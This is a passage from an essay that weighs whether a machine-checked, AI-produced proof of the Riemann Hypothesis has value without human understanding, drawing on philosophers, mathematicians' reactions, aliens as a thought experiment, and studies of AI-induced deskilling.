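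"No value at all" still seems too strong. According to Head Topics, the mathematician Ken Ono says that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Once the proof had passed the checks, their authors could drop the assumption without reading the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. They could say that this makes the theorem valuable, not its proof, and that people still get the benefit.

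They also consider AI systems that would pose the questions and prove the theorems themselves, and think something would be missing even if the results looked interesting. They argue that a language model predicts text from what mathematicians have already written, so it can only simulate mathematicians' interests, whereas real mathematicians' interests change as they understand more. This may be true of some systems, but it is a claim about how those systems work. If a system developed new questions because of what it had understood, this argument would not be a reason to exclude it.

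### The argument from rule-following

Another argument concerns whether an AI system means what we mean. Suppose a pupil gets thousands of additions right. She may have learned to add, or she may have learned to "quadd", an operation the philosopher Saul Kripke invented, drawing on Wittgenstein. Quadding gives the same answers as adding until the numbers get larger than any the pupil has met, and different answers after that. Her answers so far fit both rules equally well.

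Language models also learn from a finite number of examples. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg conclude that we can never be sure a model has learned our concepts, however reliable it has been. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. They think a model's track record can give us very strong evidence for a theorem, but never properly mathematical justification.

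They compare this evidence with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime by doing calculations with randomly chosen smaller numbers. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. Many published proofs are more likely than that to contain an error, but mathematicians still don't call the test a proof. So mathematical justification must require more than reliability.

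They don't think having a person check the model's proof solves the problem. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and the person watches for mistakes. People are bad at watching for rare mistakes. Referees are also used to the kinds of errors people make, but a model can make a mistake in a routine line that no competent mathematician would make.

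People learn from finitely many examples too, so one could say the same about them. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely end up with different concepts. They compare language models to "an alien intelligence" and say we already know that models behave in strange and arbitrary ways.

This reply makes their argument depend on the evidence more than they admit. They say the argument doesn't require models to stay unreliable. But they answer the objection about people by pointing to how strangely models behave, and many of their examples come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a system agreed with mathematicians about new cases for fifty years, we would have long experience of it as well. Only the shared biology would be missing, and it is hard to see how biology helps two number theorists agree about theta lifts.

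The argument also matters less for proofs in Lean. Tanswell and Berg worry that a model may mistranslate a written proof into code, but people had written the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the kernel's check doesn't depend on Claude's concepts. The argument is strongest when one AI system writes a proof in prose and another approves it, because both may have learned the same wrong concept. That is a good reason to be careful about substitution, but it would apply to any mind whose concepts we have had little chance to compare with ours.

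### The case against naming humans

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2024) rejects the idea that mathematics should wait for human understanding. In *Opinion 189*, he predicts that today's concerns about proof and its verification will look laughable in a hundred years. He takes a result of Kurt Gödel's to show that most short mathematical statements have very long proofs, and concludes that anything a person or machine can prove completely must be trivial. He expects interesting theorems to have partly rigorous proofs at best, and usually only experimental evidence.

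Zeilberger repeated the point in June 2026, after reading about the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics. His *Opinion 196* (Zeilberger, 2026) calls Fermat's Last Theorem "utterly trivial" in the eyes of God because humans can prove it, and the four-colour theorem slightly less trivial. He expects people to keep doing mathematics for fun, as they play chess, except for perhaps fifty professional grandmasters. He hopes that computers will refuse to waste their time on statements that interest humans.

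Some short statements have enormously long proofs, which is a good reason to expect that there are truths we will never prove. It doesn't follow that whatever we can prove is trivial, unless "trivial" just means "provable". Zeilberger's view also fits poorly with the proposal that AI systems take over the verification requirement, because he would drop the demand for rigorous proof altogether, whoever is meant to understand it.

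Leo de Moura, who created Lean, takes a more moderate position. In an interview recorded before the Riemann announcement and summarised by Head Topics, he said that if a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the usual checks, he would regard it as a major achievement even if no human could follow it at first. He thought researchers could then divide it up and study it piece by piece. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count a Lean proof of 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) as a proof of the hypothesis if nobody could read it.

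These views are compatible, because de Moura was talking about what the proof would achieve and Ellenberg about what it would give him. The first reactions in November also suggest that mathematicians can recognise an achievement before they understand it. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, who hadn't seen a manuscript but thought the result was the biggest thing that had ever happened in mathematics.

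Eugenia Cheng disagreed. She is quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". The comparison suits people who wanted to make the climb. But mathematicians whose papers assumed the hypothesis are more like surveyors who needed a measurement from the summit, and they have reason to be grateful for the proof.

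Some mathematicians would accept proofs they couldn't understand. At a forum that Physics World covered, Yang-Hui He said he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and that if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one, so be it. But on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, Steven Strogatz said that computers may soon give us correct mathematics that we can't understand, as an oracle might, and Emily Riehl agreed that an oracle would leave mathematicians unsatisfied.

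A more general objection is that it is parochial to require that the one who understands be human. The Riemann Hypothesis is about primes, and whether it is true doesn't depend on people existing. If a French journal treated every proof as incomplete until a French person understood it, foreign mathematicians would find this ridiculous, even if French people funded the journal and enjoyed reading it. According to this objection, requiring a human is no better.

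One reply is that the journal's rule protects nothing because the French can learn a proof from anyone else, whereas if no human understands a proof, we have nobody to learn it from in the usual way. But this reply depends on our needing someone to learn from, which isn't obviously the same as needing a human.

### What if aliens understood the proof?

We can separate these two needs with a thought experiment. Suppose we make contact with aliens who have done mathematics for much longer than we have. They proved the Riemann Hypothesis thousands of years ago, and their children learn the argument at school. Understanding it requires keeping several thousand relations in mind at once, which the aliens find easy and no human can do. They send us a formal proof, and every kernel accepts it.

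De Toffoli and Duede would have to say that we have an answer but no solution. If a proof counts as a solution only when human mathematicians understand it, then the aliens don't have a solution either, which is hard to believe when their children can explain why the theorem is true. It would be better to say that the aliens have a solution and we don't. Similarly, the proof has passed through all five of Tao's stages in the aliens' community, including textbooks, so it would be strange for him to call it incomplete without adding "for us". Goldreich can say that human mathematicians aim at human understanding, but he has no reason to tell the aliens that they should too.

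Weatherall and Wolfson think the value of proofs lies in a shared practice. The aliens have one, so Weatherall and Wolfson should say that the proof has value in the aliens' practice and will have some in ours when it gives our mathematicians ideas. Tanswell and Berg would warn that the aliens may not mean what we do by "prime". The aliens would have as much reason to doubt our proofs as we have to doubt theirs, but they would trust each other's for the same reasons we trust ours.

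All these views therefore remain tenable after the thought experiment, but only if "human" means something like "one of us" or "someone in our community". Using the word "human" has caused no problems until now because every known mathematician has been human.

People who would accept any capable mind also have a problem. If it's enough for someone somewhere to understand the proof, then it met their requirement thousands of years ago, before Riemann had stated the hypothesis and before anyone on Earth had heard of the aliens. We couldn't use such a requirement to decide when to accept a proof. Its defenders should add that we need good reasons to think the aliens understand the proof, and some way to question them about it. De Moura doesn't have this problem, because his confidence would come from the kernels, regardless of where the proof came from.

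Now suppose some of the aliens settle here. They referee papers, find mistakes we can confirm, and admit their own. They can't convey the whole Riemann argument to us, but they can explain any part we ask about. After twenty years, a journal would seem prejudiced if it rejected a referee's report because the referee wasn't human. The aliens' relationship with us has changed since they first made contact, but their understanding hasn't.

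### A requirement of species or of role

The verification requirement could mean that whoever understands the result has to be human. Or it could mean that whoever understands it, human or not, has to explain it to us, answer our objections and bear responsibility for it. Until recently the difference didn't matter in practice, because only humans could do these things.

AI systems can already do some of the explaining. Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. The second batch had ten problems, and experts refereed the solutions of four AI systems for correctness and quality of exposition. For seven of them, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. But Tao finds that AI-written proofs often spend pages on trivial steps and cover the new ideas too briefly, so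 they may not yet explain as well as a good speaker.

If an AI system explains a proof successfully, some readers will be able to give Tao's talk themselves. The proof then meets both versions of the requirement, because a human understands it. The two versions lead to different conclusions when nobody has had time to learn the proof yet, or when it is too much for any one person to learn. In those cases the system might still explain each part and what the other parts contribute. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups on a similar basis, although its parts were divided among about a hundred people.

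Answering objections means dealing with questions that the original explanation didn't anticipate. For example, a referee might ask what would go wrong without a certain assumption. An AI system can reply at once, and if the proof is formal, Lean can sometimes test the reply. In other cases the referee has to know enough to judge the answer, and someone who couldn't follow any of the answers would have to take them on trust.

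Responsibility is the hardest part of the role to transfer. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems. Taking responsibility for a mistake usually means correcting or withdrawing the paper, spending time on repairs, and losing some reputation if the mistake was careless. When a sign error turned up in October, OpenAI withdrew the three affected manuscripts. The model that had written them could not withdraw them itself and had no reputation to lose.

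One mind doesn't have to fill every part of the role, though. Alpöge can take responsibility for the Riemann proof while Claude answers most of the technical questions. This is uncomfortable, because if someone finds a serious problem, he can only promise to ask Claude and have the answer checked. But journal editors also take responsibility for papers they can't follow, by relying on authors and referees who can.

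It seems more reasonable to require that whoever understands the mathematics fill the role than that they be human. This requirement explains why human understanding has mattered so much, and we can use it to assess new kinds of mathematicians. It is also demanding, since an AI system that understood a proof perfectly but couldn't tell us anything about it would fail, as the aliens would have before they made contact.

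### Could an AI system belong to the community?

Tao might reply, as might Weatherall and Wolfson, that mathematics is more than a set of jobs. Mathematicians belong to a community that decides which questions are worth asking and trains the people who will ask the next ones. Weatherall and Wolfson imagine an AI system that knows one mathematician's style and interests and works as a close collaborator, or one that develops new theorems and writes textbooks about them. They agree such systems would be useful, but they call the text itself "essentially sterile" and think the contribution to mathematics is whatever the human reader then does with it.

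The aliens make this hard to accept as a general principle. If a resident alien's question started a new field, we would say the alien had contributed to mathematics without first asking about the biology of its brain. AI systems are closer to us than the aliens in one respect, because they learned mathematics from our papers and textbooks, but they are further away in others. A company can alter or retire a model whenever it likes, so colleagues can't rely on it as a member of the community, since its character might change with the next update. The company's interests may also influence which problems the model works on.

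Copying is also a problem, because a company could add a thousand copies of a model to the mathematical community in an afternoon. If each copy counted as a mathematician, the company alone could make a theorem generally accepted. So even if an AI system could be a colleague, its copies shouldn't each count as a separate one.

This question affects the prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. The rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) require publication, a two-year wait and "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute alone judges whether a solution has gained this acceptance, and it doesn't have to explain its decision. None of these conditions mentions understanding or explicitly requires the community's members to be human.

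The institute does seem to want understanding. De Toffoli and Duede quote its explanation that it asks for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". But if a qualifying journal published Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians went on accepting it only because the kernels had, it could apparently meet all three conditions without anyone understanding it. If journals adopted Tao's rule, the proof couldn't be published, and so couldn't qualify, until somebody could give the talk. The prize might then depend on human understanding because journal editors required it, although it isn't one of the institute's conditions.

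### If the understanding is good for the machine

Suppose an AI system is conscious and understanding the primes is good for it, as it is for a mathematician. Nobody knows whether any system is like this, but if one were, would its understanding substitute for ours?

That depends on what there is to make up. Someone might think that understanding makes the world better wherever it occurs, and that it doesn't matter who has it. On this view the aliens had already added something valuable to the universe before we met them, and an AI system that understood the Riemann proof would do the same. It might even add more than we could, if its understanding were deeper or if there were many copies of it. (Whether a thousand copies with the same thought add a thousand times as much is another question.)

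But understanding is also good for the one who has it, and no one else can have that benefit on their behalf. A mathematician who has spent her life wanting to know why the primes behave as they do may be glad that somebody knows, but she still doesn't know why. Similarly, a person's loneliness doesn't matter less because their neighbour has plenty of friends.

Goldreich's humanism leads to the same conclusion. He objects to treating people as means because the purpose of mathematics is their understanding. If an AI system could also benefit from understanding, we would have a reason to care about its understanding for its own sake. Mathematics would then be for that system too, and people would still have their own reasons for wanting to understand.

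## What would be lost if only machines understood?

People sometimes want to understand things for practical purposes, which a machine might serve better than people can. If people studied the primes only to make better codes, and a machine designed better codes without their help, they would lose only a means of getting what they wanted. Most of the losses that mathematicians and philosophers fear are less simple, because people also value understanding for itself.

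In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but doesn't tell us why the answers are correct. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus or a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture, and they think we should use its answers. To make their defence of human science as hard as possible, they assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research. Then they ask what people would still lack.

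### Extending results and asking new questions

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, where the theorem implies that the difference between two positive cubes is never itself a cube. The first few cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and the differences between neighbours are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gives 6 and 6. He noticed a similar pattern with every power. Taking differences of nth powers n times always gives a row of the same number, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

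The story supports a letter that Gowers declined to sign. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that AI companies' race to solve famous problems could do lasting harm. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight, The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, they fear that if AI just supplies the proof, a problem may no longer lead to the further questions and new areas of study that usually come from working on it.

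Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve, but he thinks the letter treats one mathematical temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems. For the second group, understanding is a means to solutions, and a machine that supplies the solutions replaces that means, even if they miss the work.

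Sometimes the solution to a problem teaches people very little. A polynomial in one variable with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, such as 3x + 2, and another polynomial undoes it, in this case (x − 2)/3. The Jacobian conjecture was that something similar holds for polynomials in several variables. It had been open since 1884 when, in July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample. The counterexample is a few lines long, and anyone can check it. *Mathematics and AI*, an essay on the University of Oxford's computer science site, uses it as the main example of AI settling a major problem without adding any understanding.

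A machine could also ask the next question, and there is no danger of running out of questions. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) considers what would follow if AI solved every problem in the Langlands programme, a huge set of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. He says that concluding AI had "solved number theory" would be as naive as thinking the periodic table solved chemistry.

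It is less clear whether people could learn anything from the way a machine does mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who predicts that a system with no access to human mathematics would fail to prove most theorems whose present proofs depend on theories, meaning bodies of concepts and results that mathematicians have built up over time. If he is right, machines that go far beyond us will need theories too, and people may be able to study those theories. If he is wrong, Sarnak says, mathematicians would know that statements they care about are true without understanding why.

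People can only ask questions they understand. Someone who has never heard of the zeta function doesn't want to know where its zeros lie. If people understand less, they can ask fewer questions, and the machine has to choose more of the questions for them.

Heidari and Mohseni object to letting a machine choose what to research, even if it knows our values perfectly. A system that could predict an election with certainty still couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison works well for a choice between research on malaria and ageing. It is weaker for pure mathematics, where the public has never had a vote, although Heidari and Mohseni would take that as a reason to consult more people. A machine can probably replace our ability to extend results, but not our having a say in which results to look for, if we value that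 say for itself.

### Noticing and contesting errors

Noticing errors is more clearly a means to an end. If a system never made mistakes, or if other systems caught them all, nobody would need to understand its work to correct it. But it is hard to tell whether either condition holds. A system that has beaten human experts so far may do worse in a new field, and its accuracy doesn't show that it pursues our ends. Similar systems that check its work may share its faults. Heidari and Mohseni accept that if people could verifiably solve these problems, this reason for understanding would be weaker.

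Kernels catch errors in formal proofs but not bad assumptions, and Park argues that no system can be the only auditor of its own assumptions. He proposes public offices of mathematical assurance, funded by governments and not by AI companies. Their mathematicians would examine machine reasoning used in infrastructure, cryptography, medicine and finance, much as air-safety investigators examine crashes. An investigator doesn't need to be able to design the aircraft but must understand it well enough to know what to ask the manufacturer.

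To contest a result, people need to know what it assumes as well as whether it contains mistakes. Suppose an AI system calculates that a dam is safe in any flood likely to occur in a hundred years. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, the people living below the dam may think a hundred years is too short. They can't make this objection unless somebody tells them that the calculation depends on that figure. Another AI system could tell them, as a lawyer explains a contract to a client. They would then need only enough understanding to recognise what is at stake for them, which is much less than the calculation requires.

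### Depending on whoever owns the machines

For most of the history of mathematics, anyone with a library, some training and a lot of time could study it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which more than 3,000 people have signed, lists as one of the subject's values that nobody should, in principle, need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof with models that the public couldn't use at the time. Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free use of its best released models, and sometimes early access, though it has never paid him. Most mathematicians have no such arrangement, and a company can end one at any time.

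The declaration's signatories also worry that companies will steer research towards questions that are easy to automate. Gowers is fairly relaxed about this. He says that if a company produced results that mathematicians found dull, no amount of money would change their minds. They would point out what the system couldn't do, and the company would feel challenged to do it. This seems true at the moment, but it will stay true only while there are mathematicians who know enough to judge what the system can and can't do.

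Better machines don't restore this independence, because the more a machine can do, the more its owner controls. Changing who owns the machines might help. Heidari and Mohseni recommend open or publicly governed models for science, which would free researchers from the companies but leave them dependent on the models. If somebody switched off a public model, people could continue only the work they understood themselves.

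Independence is valuable mostly as protection against high prices, bad decisions and sudden withdrawal. But Heidari and Mohseni also defend it as part of governing ourselves. Citizens whose laws all came from a wise and generous neighbouring country might have no complaint about any of them and still reasonably want to write their own.

### Who would look after mathematics?

Gowers worries most about the end of mathematical culture. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he first imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but no one knows what to do with them, and reviving the subject takes decades. He then imagines that AI makes people unwilling to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be far larger than today's, but with no community that understands any part of it.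 Almost all of mathematics would be like some fields today that survive only in old papers nobody reads.

His timetable is probably too short if the only change is that no one new joins. Suppose mathematicians work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread. Three quarters of them would still be working ten years after the last newcomer arrived, and half would be after twenty. But the youngest would by then be around fifty, and Park estimates that a student who started then would need to train for ten to fifteen years. A small speciality with a dozen experts could disappear much sooner.

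Decline on this scale could happen without anyone deciding on it. Park describes a university that freezes one post, drops a course in complex analysis and admits one fewer student, each time for a sensible reason. In September 2023 West Virginia University voted to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to reduce a deficit. AI could not yet do research then. Now that it can, Park expects administrators to conclude that they no longer need to pay anyone to understand what machines can prove and check.

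In practice, machines could do a lot to replace the missing mathematicians. A system that understood the old papers could explain them to anyone who asked, which is what the survivors of the pandemic lack. Gowers raises this objection to his own view. He suggests that future mathematicians might select from the many machine results and write books that make them coherent, then asks why a later version of ChatGPT couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader. He thinks something would still be missing if people learned pieces of mathematics privately, because they would no longer have a shared subject to talk about. A machine could deliberately teach many people the same pieces, but he finds the idea of a system with that kind of social influence alarming.

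So the succession matters both as a means and for itself. Machines may be able to preserve what mathematicians know, but they can't make anyone want to learn it, and a community of mathematicians is made of people who do. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, therefore want the profession to care less about who proved what and more about looking after a shared culture. They would hire people for their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers. They also respect colleagues who refuse to use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan". *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) goes further and urges all mathematicians to refuse, arguing that AI tools "short-circuit human understanding". Universal refusal seems unlikely, but a minority of refusers would be useful to everyone else if the skills of those who rely on AI faded.

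### Does skill fade?

Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine (2025) that his understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty", and that handing rigorous work to AI could harm researchers' ability to think. Nobody has measured this in mathematicians, but there is some evidence from doctors, school pupils and programmers.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors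 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is large, but lost skill may not explain all of it. Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, also below the earlier figure without AI. Either their skill had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed too, such as the patients or the workload.

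Experiments on learners can rule out that kind of explanation. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. Other pupils used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam as pupils who had practised without a chatbot. The harm therefore came from a particular way of using AI, and better design removed most of it.

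Heidari and Mohseni cite a newer experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who had it write the code, though participants chose for themselves how to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help on tasks such as mathematics problems, people did worse on their own and were more likely to give up.

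The studies of learners are good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it. They provide little evidence about whole research communities. The longest ran for months, while training a mathematician takes years. The pupils and programmers were learning material that other people already understood, for tests with known answers. No one could yet have followed a research field through a decade of AI use.

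A field can also fare better or worse than its average member. If ninety-five of a hundred specialists forget how to check a certain kind of argument, the other five can still check it and teach it. But a field whose members all keep their skills will die out if they have no students. Researchers would have to count how many people can still do each kind of work unaided, and how many of them are young, to detect the loss that Gowers fears.

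### Understanding as an achievement

Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists who signed the letter, draws the same contrast as Cheng between climbing Everest and arriving by air, according to Hindustan Times. Duncan Pritchard's theory of achievement explains why the difference might matter. In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), he describes an achievement as a success that people owe to their own ability. If a gust of wind blows an archer's bad shot onto the target, the hit is not an achievement, even if the arrow lands where a skilled shot would have.

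Pritchard thinks achievements are valuable for their own sake when they involve overcoming a serious obstacle or using considerable skill. Knowledge often involves neither. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the station then knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Understanding is different, according to Pritchard, because people have to make the connections themselves. He concludes that understanding is always this valuable kind of achievement. If so, no machine can make up for the loss of human understanding, because a success that people owe to a machine's ability isn't their own achievement.

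Daniel Whiting objects in *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (2012) that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. The player who grasps how Pong works from one short sentence seems to prove him right, since doing so involved no obstacle and hardly any skill. Pritchard's argument therefore doesn't cover all understanding, but it still covers hard cases such as coming to understand theta lifts, which is certainly an achievement.

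Anyone who uses the argument against AI faces a more awkward problem. If understanding gets its value from being difficult, then a machine that explained the Riemann proof beautifully would make understanding it less valuable. Gowers finds it extremely satisfying to solve a problem after months or years of struggle, but he is wary of an argument that would have us resist doing mathematics the easy way because a tiny fraction of people love doing it the slow way. Most people who want to know why a theorem is true would gladly take the clear explanation, so they must value seeing why at least as much as the struggle.

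Machines threaten the chance to be first to prove a theorem more than the chance to understand it. Gowers has twice watched GPT-5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem he was fond of and had thought hard about. He says it felt strange and rather unpleasant, but he was also quite pleased, much as he is when another mathematician solves a problem he likes. Only one person can be the first to prove a theorem, and everyone else has always had to settle for understanding it afterwards. If a machine proves it first, people can still understand the proof, provided it is within human reach.

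Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. On his view, machines that generate theorems haven't taken over the work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found a similar attitude in interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July. Even those who thought AI might become better at every mathematical task said this wouldn't change why people might want to do mathematics.

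That may be enough to keep people doing mathematics, but it wouldn't justify making patients wait for a cure so that scientists can have the achievement of understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni concede this, and would allow a treatment to be used while researchers are still working out why it works. In an exceptional emergency, they would even allow the research itself to proceed without the work of understanding, if the people affected or their representatives chose this democratically and openly, and the results got priority for later study.

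### If nothing practical were lost

In June 2000 *Nature* published Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, set in a world where the practical losses hardly arise. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research twenty-five years earlier. A gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than ordinary humans and share their findings in a form that ordinary brains can't take in. Human scientists now interpret metahuman science by studying the few accounts that reach them and taking apart metahuman inventions to find out how they work. Humans benefit from those inventions, live amid plenty and are in no danger of dying out.

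In this world, somebody extends every result and, we can suppose, corrects every error. Successive generations of human scientists still publish and argue with one another about the metahumans' work. Most of the means are therefore in place, so readers who still feel that these people have lost something must be thinking of something else.

One possible loss is independence. Humans rely completely on the metahumans' goodwill, and although it hasn't failed them, they could do nothing if it did. Another possible loss is achievement. Human scientists know they will probably never make another original discovery, and they understand only scraps of the science that shapes their lives.

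Chiang's narrator doesn't despair about this, and one of his arguments for carrying on is that metahumans may overlook things that matter to humans. For example, they might never think to look for a therapy that would let adults raise their own intelligence step by step, which could close the gap between the two groups. Even minds that answer every question better than we do may not ask the questions that matter to us, so leaving understanding to them could still be a practical loss.

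If the metahumans thought of everything humans might want, the interpreters would have no practical reason left to continue, but it would be odd to tell them to stop. People learn ancient Greek to read Homer, although there are excellent translations and no one expects them to discover a new line. The interpreters would gain less than scientists once did, but for some of them it would be worth spending a career on.

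### Hasn't understanding always been lost?

One could object that none of this is new. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Most people never understood any of it. Hindustan Times notes that Socrates complained about writing and others feared the ball-point pen and the calculator, usually without good reason. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Parts of mathematics, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already exceed what any individual can absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily bad.

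Heidari and Mohseni reply that nobody has to understand everything. They judge a practice by whether it makes the community more or less able to explain, challenge and carry on its own work. They see two differences from the past. When people stopped doing a task, the understanding it required usually passed to somebody else, such as a toolmaker or a specialist, who could answer questions about it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its mistakes.

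The first difference is real but less clear-cut than they suggest. Nobody took over understanding the forgotten fields that Gowers mentions. Those fields can be recovered because somebody wrote them down for human readers and some people still have the training to read them.

Losing understanding is also different from failing to gain it. Suppose mathematicians understand all 1,000 theorems in some field, and a machine then proves 9,000 more that nobody understands. The proportion that people understand falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, but no one has forgotten anything. Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood results as one indicator of how far a field depends on AI. This indicator could be misleading, because the gap could widen even if mathematicians understood more each year. Understanding would be lost in the ordinary sense only if people became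 less able to understand, because their skills faded or because nobody took their place.

The second difference seems to me the stronger part of the reply. When a calculator gives an absurd answer, its user can often tell, because she knows roughly what the answer should be. If AI systems choose the problem, solve it, review the solution and explain what it means, there may be no stage where a person would notice a mistake. Nguyen's village of interpreters would notice, but only if the village exists and people keep joining it. So the objection is right that a community can do without understanding most of its results, but it still needs people who are able to understand the ones that turn out to matter.

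Heidari discloses that Claude drafted the wording of this reply from her ideas and that she then edited it. By her own standard, that is acceptable as long as she can defend the reply without Claude's help. The same standard suggests how a field should treat results that no one understands yet. Heidari and Mohseni would have researchers label these results, say when an argument relies on one, and work first on understanding those that many other findings depend on or whose failure would do the most harm. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof of it that no one understood would be among the first to work on.

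## Can what a machine understands be taught to humans?

Daniel Litt suggests that people might fail to understand a machine's proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex to understand in a lifetime of reading. According to Head Topics, he expects that many mathematicians would work through a badly explained proof with help from AI systems. If the proof were too complex, they would be surer of something they already strongly believed, but their working lives would hardly change.

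If every opaque proof is just badly explained, people will rely on the machine's understanding for only a few months or years before they understand the result themselves. But if there are proofs no human can understand, a machine's understanding of them may be the only kind there will ever be.

Someone who reads five difficult pages a day, 250 days a year, would get through roughly 50,000 pages in forty years, so nobody could finish a proof much longer than that at this pace. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to shorten the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to fewer than 10,000 pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000, Head Topics reports. At the same pace, one person could read 10,000 pages in eight years and 1,000 in less than one.

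### What people managed to explain in 2026

The clearest success so far is the unit distance problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its model's counterexample on 20 May 2026, mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context. Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the result itself, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That improvement is better evidence of understanding than a tidy write-up, because someone who can only repeat an argument can't extend it.

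Another case concerns a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The relevant zeros of the zeta function lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts them all on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had been able to rule out zeros only in a band along each edge that narrows farther along the strip. One of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October argues that none lie beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none lie below 1/8. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the strip to a road with eight equal lanes and no cars in the two outer ones.

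By 19 October, specialists broadly agreed that this result was correct. But according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them at once. kwnorton (2026) notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that people had edited one of the two manuscripts, the one with the weaker bound of 11/12, to make it readable.

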